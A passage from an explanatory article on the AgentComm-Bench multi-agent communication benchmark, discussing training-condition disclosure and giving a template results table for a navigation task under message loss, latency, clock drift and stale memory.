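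That would be less harmful than memorising a battle, because a team that can cope with lost messages has learned something useful, even if its designers trained it to improve their reported results. But readers may mistake tolerance of lost messages for general robustness, when the same team might fail if it received false ones. Stating the training conditions partly reduces this risk. Benchmark designers could reduce it further by changing one of the compulsory impairments every year, or by keeping one secret until authors submit their methods. Both options require continuing work, which no one has yet volunteered to do.

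### A results table to copy

The table below applies these suggestions to the navigation task in AgentComm-Bench. Each row is one condition. Three columns give the share of waypoints reached by a silent team, a team that sends each message once (Full-Comm) and a team that sends each message twice (ResilientComm), with the published load in bits per step. Two more columns give the NPD. The last column is for the difference between the two communicating teams, with its 95% interval, which readers need to choose between them. For trained teams, a note under the table should give the number of training runs and the impairments used in training. The agents here are hand-written, and each result covers 30 episodes.

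An empty cell means that no number has been published.

| Condition | No messages (0 bits) | One copy (153,600 bits) | Two copies (307,200 bits) | NPD, one copy | NPD, two copies | Lead of two copies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.6% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0% | 0% | |
| 20% loss | 3.6% | | | | | |
| 40% loss | 3.6% | 55.0% | 86.1% | 43.1% | 11.0% | |
| 50% loss | 3.6% | | | | | |
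| 80% loss | 3.6% | 10.0% | 21.9% | 89.7% | 77.4% | |
| 100 ms latency | 3.6% | | | | | |
| 300 ms latency | 3.6% | | | | | |
| 500 ms latency | 3.6% | 65.8% | | 31.9% | | |
| Clocks up to 10 steps apart | 3.6% | 52.2% | 69.7% | 46.0% | 27.9% | |
| Memory 20 steps out of date | 3.6% | 2.5% | | 97.4% | | |

The table has no entries for the communicating teams under the four conditions that Bansal and Gangwani recommend by name. The last column is also empty, because they show the spread between episodes only as shading on their plots. A reader can roughly estimate the uncertainty by treating the 360 waypoints as independent, which at 40% loss gives a lead of 31 points, give or take about 6. But the waypoints aren't independent, and both teams played the same layouts, so calculating the interval properly requires the score of each episode.
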